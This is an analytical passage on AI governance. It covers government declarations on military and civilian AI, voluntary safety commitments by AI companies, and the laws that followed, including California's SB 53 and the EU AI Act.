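The United States brought its own text to the Hague summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It revised the draft and announced 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. The number rose to 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023) and to 54 by March 2024. That month, participants from 60 countries met to discuss the declaration and planned three working groups (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024).

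The declaration on military AI required little of the United States, which wrote it. Steene and Jenks (2023) go through it clause by clause in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene had helped to develop the declaration at the Pentagon. They trace the clause on bias to an existing Pentagon ethical principle. For the clause on oversight by senior officials, they give the example of the review that an existing Pentagon directive requires for most autonomous weapons. Governments without such rules had more to do, because endorsers promised to "implement these measures" and to publish appropriate information about how they were doing so.

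The declaration's standing under Donald Trump is unclear. His government opposed the 2025 UN resolution on military AI, though the United States had backed a similar text in 2024. The United States' *Explanation of vote* called American practice the "gold standard" and cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, but left out the declaration, which 54 governments had endorsed at American request. Other governments seem to have lost interest too. They listed the declaration in Seoul among the initiatives they wanted to complement, but did not mention it in A Coruña.

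### How precise the military texts are

REAIM (2026) published the A Coruña text as a step towards putting the earlier principles into practice. The Seoul wording in the table comes from The Readable's *Full statement* (2024).

| Subject | Political Declaration, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal checks on weapons | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Encourage "effective legal review procedures" | "Conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons |
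| Testing | "Appropriate and rigorous", throughout a system's life | Discuss protocols for testing | Write testing into doctrine and procurement |
| Records | Design and data that a country's own defence staff can audit | Outputs that staff can explain and trace | Audit trails and a way to report incidents |
| Responsible officials | Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | "Robust national oversight mechanisms", as a subject for discussion | A national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
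| Human role | Trained operators, and the ability to switch a system off | "Human judgement and control over the use of force" | Decision aids "should support, not replace" human judgement |

The A Coruña text is more precise than the Seoul one. A critic could check whether a defence ministry has appointed a responsible AI officer, but could hardly check whether it has encouraged effective procedures. But governments promised less in 2026 in two respects. They dropped the Seoul clause on human control of nuclear weapons. They also stopped referring to control over the use of force, and wrote that the degree of human involvement should depend on the context, the system, and its risks and benefits.

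More precise wording does not always bring a stronger commitment. At A Coruña in 2026, governments "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take the listed steps, and they would share information only where this is consistent with national security. Endorsers of the 2023 American declaration said they "will" implement its measures. On most of the subjects in the table, the 2023 text was therefore at least as demanding as the 2026 text.

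### Why fewer governments signed in 2026

Reuters found support for two explanations. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements.

A vote at the United Nations supports the first explanation. In December 2025, two months before A Coruña, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. A similar text had won about as much support in 2024, even though the United States changed sides between the two votes. If poor relations had made governments reluctant to join any joint text, the resolution should have lost votes too. But governments that voted for it agreed mainly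 to more talks, whereas those that endorsed the A Coruña text accepted a list of procedures for their own armed forces. There was a similar gap between votes and promises in the case of the pledge on anti-satellite tests.

More than 50 governments accepted legal reviews, rigorous testing and audits when they endorsed the American declaration in 2023 and 2024, so the same demands can hardly explain why so many held back in 2026. The difference was that the United States no longer wanted their signatures, so allies could not please Washington by signing in A Coruña as they had by endorsing the declaration in 2023.

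Neither explanation works for every country. The United States had written similar demands before, so its refusal reflects a change of president. China had already turned down the less precise Seoul text and had recommended working through the UN since 2023. It did not vote against the December 2025 resolution or abstain on it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which are missing from the Spanish list, were leaving the landmine treaty at about that time because of Russia. Finland was leaving it too, but endorsed the A Coruña text. The ten governments that joined late may only have needed more time to get approval at home.

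Both explanations probably hold for the remaining governments. A more concrete text made them consider what endorsement might require, and they had less to gain from endorsing it without the United States. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting restrictions but afraid of limiting themselves while adversaries did not. If he is right, the cheap-talk model predicts that an unenforced promise will not restrain them.

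### Civilian summits and the move away from safety

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify the risks together and to build a shared scientific understanding of them.

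| Text | Endorsers | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Severe risks from advanced AI |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | The same, with plans for risk thresholds |
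| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Access, jobs and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Development and sharing the benefits |
| Paris, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | No | No | Severe risks from advanced AI |

The ministers in Seoul came closest to making a promise that could be checked. They planned to define, by the next summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. At that summit, in Paris in February 2025, governments agreed on no thresholds and issued a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The hosts had also renamed the event from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit, and India later called its own the AI Impact Summit.

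The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Since Britain objected that the statement contained too little, its refusal does not suggest that it feared the commitment would be a burden.

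The United States and Britain, which had declined to sign the Paris statement, both signed a year later in New Delhi, where governments concentrated on wider access to AI and listed mostly voluntary initiatives. The same American government that rejected the Paris statement accepted the New Delhi one, which required it to do nothing new. Choices like this are better evidence than the total number of signatories that countries sign more readily when less is demanded of them. The totals are hard to compare because the British government invited only a small group to Bletchley, while India invited much of the world.

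Safety returned to the agenda in November 2026, when Emmanuel Macron gathered a much smaller group in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine AI companies and nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations of AI models in a standard format. The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and outsiders can check whether these exist. The signatories were vaguer about serious incidents, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadlines and appointed nobody to monitor compliance. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

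Earlier declarations seem to have done little to make the Paris declaration easier. Its signatories cited several forerunners, including the promises companies made in Seoul and a Security Council meeting, but none of the declarations governments had issued at the four summits. If each declaration had made the next one easier, the signatories should have cited the earlier ones.

### Do overlapping declarations weaken one another?

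In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued that powerful states benefit when international rules are scattered among many agreements. A powerful government can take a question to whichever forum suits it, a practice called forum shopping, and weaker governments struggle to combine against it in all of them. Forum shopping could also dilute norms, because a government that dislikes one text can point to its support for a milder one.

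Governments had several forums to choose from in November 2026. Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic coercion (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Britain and Japan signed both this declaration and the Paris text. On 21 November, the 128 members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Four days later, a General Assembly committee split 79 to 57 over the UN's role in governing civilian AI (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

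The American position on military AI looks like forum shopping. In 2025 the United States rejected any attempt by the UN to "assert control over AI" but said it would welcome discussion in other forums. Three months later it declined to sign at A Coruña, even though that meeting was held outside the UN.

Defenders of repetition reply that governments settle on a common vocabulary by using the same words in successive texts. The clause on bias supports this view. The Pentagon first promised "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", NATO adopted a very similar sentence, and the United States put it into the Political Declaration. Governments have also kept the idea that responsibility stays with people. They agreed in Seoul that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and repeated the point in other words in A Coruña.

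The summits also helped create a larger forum. According to a Dutch diplomat in a United Nations transcript, the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, jointly tabled the UN resolution on military AI. Klare reports that the resolution authorised three days of talks among UN members in 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, count such talks as a new forum on norms for military AI. It includes governments that never signed a summit text, but it also adds to the overlap among forums.

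Between Seoul and A Coruña, governments kept the phrase "human involvement" but dropped "control over the use of force", so critics have less text to hold them to. Merging the forums would not fix this. The talks on conventional weapons already include nearly all the important military powers, and any of them can block a decision. Nearly 100 governments wanted a binding treaty there, but the United States, Russia and Israel refused. Overlapping forums give reluctant powers an excuse, but those powers would probably be just as reluctant without the overlap.

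### Looking for changed conduct

The A Coruña text adds little to existing law on weapons reviews. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties, including most of the endorsers, to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Few states are known to have a formal procedure for doing so. If more set one up after 2026, the declaration might deserve some credit.

The American rules on autonomous weapons and AI ethics came before the declarations, so the declarations cannot have caused them. The Pentagon did change its procurement rules in January 2026, when it ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. That change limits what suppliers can forbid and is unrelated to the testing requirements that governments endorsed in A Coruña a month later.

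The civilian declarations have been followed by more concrete action. After Bletchley, an international panel of scientists began publishing regular reports on the risks of advanced AI, and several governments set up institutes to test models. The institutes formed a network, which the Paris signatories want to use to make test results comparable. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. Britain and the United States had announced their institutes by the time they signed at Bletchley, so the declaration did not cause those two, but it may have encouraged others.

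### Answers to the five questions

1. *What did governments promise, and at what cost?* In the early texts, they promised mostly to talk and to use AI responsibly. The Political Declaration and the A Coruña text describe real procedures, which were nearly free for the United States and would mean more work for armies that lack them. Governments gave up no weapon and no option, and there was nothing to ratify.

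2. *Who joined, in what order, and were critical states among them?* The critical states joined first and then left, which is the reverse of what a cascade requires. China signed in The Hague and the United States signed in The Hague and Seoul, but neither signed in A Coruña. About a third of the world's states endorsed the Seoul text, and a fall followed. In the civilian series both countries signed the first and fourth summits' texts, and in between each refused at least one that the other accepted.

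3. *Did a forum or monitor keep the promise alive?* There were many forums, and the UN now has one on military AI that does not depend on a host's enthusiasm. No monitor reports on whether endorsers carry out what they signed. The civilian testing institutes examine models, which is useful but different from examining governments.

4. *Did later steps become costlier and more binding?* The military texts became more precise between 2023 and 2026 while the commitment behind them weakened, and none became binding. The civilian texts became less demanding until November 2026, when a small group asked more of itself.

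5. *Did conduct change, compared with what would have happened anyway?* On the military side there is no clear case of a weapon, review or purchase that a declaration altered. The institutes and the scientific reports are the best results of the civilian series, and some of them would have existed without it.

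## AI companies' safety promises and the laws that followed

Governments that issued declarations on AI also asked the companies that build it for promises. The Biden administration obtained the first set at the White House in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced a second at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Governments organised both sets and treated them as first steps towards rules, so they raise the same question as states' promises, which is whether easily made commitments can start a norm cascade. Company promises also allow a test that the other cases don't, because a legislature can turn them into laws that bind the companies.

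The companies meant their promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the White House text reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. The administration announced on the same day that it would pursue bipartisan legislation (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called the promises a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

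### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight promises:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack their own models to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, a practice called red-teaming.
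2. Work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify audio and images made by AI.
6. Publish what their models can and cannot do, with the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
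8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises required very little when the first seven companies signed them. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

The Seoul promises went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen signatories: the original seven, Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu is Chinese, although China's government signed neither Seoul declaration. The companies repeated the eight earlier promises as "current best practices" and agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, each company would:

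- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards;
- explain how its safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds;
- describe what it would do if a model reached one;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not reduce the risk enough.

Keeping the last promise could require a company to give up the lead to a rival, so it is potentially the most demanding clause in any of the AI texts. It was still easy to sign, because each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

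Many companies missed even the deadline for publishing a policy. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. METR, which evaluates AI models, noted that four companies had joined the original sixteen by then, so at least eight of the twenty had published no policy that METR counted.

### Did the companies keep the promises of 2023?

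The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The team divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. They then looked for evidence in documents that each of the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

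| Share of indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The mean score for all sixteen companies is 53 per cent. The paper's text gives Adobe's score as 37 per cent, but only 50 per cent fits the averages it reports. Apple signed less than six months before the cut-off, so its score is not quite comparable with the others.

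Companies did best where a promise suited their business or did not apply to them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. The average score for watermarking was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so met most of those indicators without doing anything. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero on it. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Companies averaged 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

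These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises was explicitly about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Secrecy is harder to justify for rewards for reporting problems, because people need to know about the rewards to respond to them. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

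At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers made a separate promise to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. The government could directly observe whether they kept it. By late April 2024, three of the four had not allowed this testing, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The scores also show the selection effect seen in human rights treaties. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. A newsletter article from the time, *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, pointed out that many established companies already employed outside testers. Nobody recorded what each company was doing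 before it signed, so the study cannot show how much any of them changed.

### From a published framework to a legal duty

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turned much of the Seoul promise into law. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The right-hand column follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

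| Subject | Seoul promise, 2024 | California law, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one by the French summit | Write, publish and comply with one |
| Thresholds | Define "intolerable" risk and give examples | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Safeguards | Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds | Describe how the company applies them |
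| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards fail | Review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy |
| Model weights | Invest in protecting unreleased weights | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights |
| Changes of policy | Explain them publicly | Publish them with a justification within 30 days |
| Outsiders | Explain how they are involved, "if at all" | Describe the use of third parties to assess risks |
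| Information for government | Share more detail "as appropriate" | Report critical incidents within 15 days, and summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It also prohibits false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that examined the bill, explained in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies would define and publish their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them."

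SB 53 does not require companies to include the stopping clause in their frameworks, but a company that includes it must comply with it.

The European Union reached a similar result by another route. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply, and companies that sign it agree to write a safety and security framework. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Meta declined to sign, although it had promised a safety framework in Seoul. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, European companies send their plans privately to an agency, while Californian companies have to publish theirs,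 in less detail.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond California's law by requiring outside audits from 2028.

### Did the promises cause the laws?

The timing suggests that the promises did not simply cause the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any of these promises existed, and EU governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul announcement. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It had already passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 when an Assembly committee examined it four weeks after Seoul (California Assembly Committee on Privacy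 and Consumer Protection, 2024). Companies had begun publishing safety policies in September 2023, so the Seoul promise partly described what a few of them were already doing.

There is better evidence that the promises supplied wording for the laws. In the White House text, companies agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and they repeated that exact phrase in Seoul. California's SB 53 requires them to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". But supporters of the bill traced other clauses to a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed and to a Stanford index that grades AI companies on openness.

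The promises also helped legislators argue for regulation, because an opponent who called a rule unworkable had to explain why companies had promised to follow something similar. In the opening findings of SB 53, legislators noted that major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Wiener's office wrote that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". A California Senate Rules Committee analysis (2025) quotes the co-sponsors' argument that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what companies were "already voluntarily doing". The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, still objected that the bill required an impractical amount of planning for hypothetical dangers.

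The same argument may have limited what the law could demand. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee's analysis of July 2025 reproduces, he agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do. Wiener's second bill stayed much closer to what companies had promised, and shrank further on the way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the concessions that September:

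- Legislators dropped annual outside audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They allowed companies to send assessments of risks from internal use to the state in confidence, where an earlier draft had required publication.

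The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full law. Anthropic supported the bill. A company that already publishes its safety plans loses little from such a law, and gains if its rivals have to publish theirs.

The promises probably made California's law easier to pass and helped to shape it, but they did not cause it. Without them, legislators might have passed a different law, or Newsom might have vetoed a second bill. Legislators gave up some demands without abandoning the ideas behind them, most clearly in the case of audits. In July 2026, when the same Assembly committee (2026) analysed a bill for a state commission on AI safety standards, it began by defending audits.

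### Promises that delay a law

A company might also promise good behaviour to persuade legislators that they need not act. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines* suggested in 2023 that promises kept in good faith "could ease the pressure" for government regulation, and did not present this as a drawback. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul but opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024.

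Events in Washington are consistent with this suspicion. The Biden administration announced in 2023 that it would seek legislation, but when Newsom signed SB 53 more than two years later, he cited the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. However, Congress often fails to pass laws on technology, and there is no record of members citing the promises as a reason to wait. In California, the promises did not prevent a law, and the law's supporters quoted them.

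### A model of promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) analyses when a voluntary promise works among competing developers. In its model, two teams race to build a valuable AI system. A careful team pays for safety measures. A reckless team skips them and moves faster, at 1.5 times the careful team's speed in the main example, but it loses everything it has gained if a disaster follows. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

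If the prize is so large that the other costs hardly matter, two reckless teams that finish 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones do better as long as the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent. Above that, both teams would be better off if both were careful. But a reckless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so teams go on choosing recklessness until the risk reaches about 78 per cent. For any reckless speed *s*, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Rules are needed only between these boundaries, where each team's interest conflicts with what is best for both.

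Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to be careful, in an agreement that holds only if both sides make it. A team that breaks its promise loses speed as a punishment, while a team that never promised is free to be reckless. In the lower-risk part of the conflict zone, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise, punish partners who break it, and act recklessly towards anyone who refuses to promise. This way, a reckless rival gains no advantage by staying out. When the risk is higher, teams that are always careful do best, with or without an agreement.

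The result depends on how much speed a team loses by punishing a cheat. In one example, punishment slows the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5. If the careful team gives up 0.3 of its own speed to punish, it continues at 0.7 and still wins. If it has to give up 1, it stops and the cheat gets ahead, so some cheats survive. An outside institution that imposes the penalty avoids this problem because it is not in the race.

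The model relies on someone to detect and punish broken promises. Nobody had the job of detecting breaches of the 2023 and 2024 promises, and no company or government had agreed to punish them. Without a penalty, a promise becomes cheap talk. California's law adds the missing enforcement by letting the state fine a company that departs from its own published framework. The law also differs from the model because a large developer cannot opt out by refusing to promise.

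The model understates how harmful recklessness with dangerous AI could be, because it assumes that a disaster affects only the team that caused it. If a disaster could kill people outside the race, it would be better for society that both teams be careful even at levels of risk much lower than 33 per cent.

### A withdrawn pledge and a new accord

Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards has been the hardest test of a company's promise so far. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted this, since the company gave up an unenforced promise as competition made it harder to keep.

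A reasonable defence of the change is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. The successful teams in Han's model also refuse to be careful on their own, but they can rely on partners who face a penalty for breaking the same promise. Anthropic's main rivals had made a similar promise in Seoul, but none faced a penalty for breaking it.

Neither the Seoul text nor California's SB 53 ruled out the change. In Seoul, companies had agreed that their approaches might evolve if they explained why. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, but lets it rewrite the framework if it publishes a justification. The law therefore punishes a company more readily for secretly violating a commitment than for openly withdrawing it.

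On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary accord with Donald Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It is more demanding than SB 53 in one respect, because it covers the outside audits that California's legislators had given up. But at the federal level, companies were still making promises without penalties three years after describing the first set as a bridge to regulation.

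### Answers to the five questions

1. *What did governments promise, and at what cost?* Here the promises came from companies. In 2023 they agreed largely to things that some of them already did or that suited their business. The Seoul clause on stopping was free to sign but could become extremely expensive, and Anthropic's retreat shows how a company may respond when it does. The cost of being caught was mostly embarrassment until California added fines, which are small for companies of this size.

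2. *Who joined, in what order, and were critical states among them?* The leading American developers joined first, so the critical companies were there from the start, as the critical states were at Helsinki. Later signatories had weaker records. Few Chinese developers took part, and DeepSeek was not among the sixteen in Seoul.

3. *Did a forum or monitor keep the promise alive?* No official monitor checked the 2023 promises, and university researchers did the work two years later. The French summit gave companies a deadline, which many missed. California's emergency services office now receives incident reports and has to publish its first annual summary from January 2027.

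4. *Did later steps become costlier and more binding?* They became more binding, and faster than in any of the cases between states. It took 16 months to get from a voluntary framework in Seoul to a legal duty in California. Legislators managed this partly by leaving out the most expensive promise. They could also impose the law on companies that objected, by majority vote. No body can do that to states, which have to consent to each new obligation, and for that reason this case says little about whether declarations between governments will harden.

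5. *Did conduct change, compared with what would have happened anyway?* More companies published safety policies after Seoul, and the deadline probably hurried some of them. There is much less evidence that they protected their models better or shared more with governments. The California law may produce better evidence, because companies now have to report incidents that they could previously keep to themselves.
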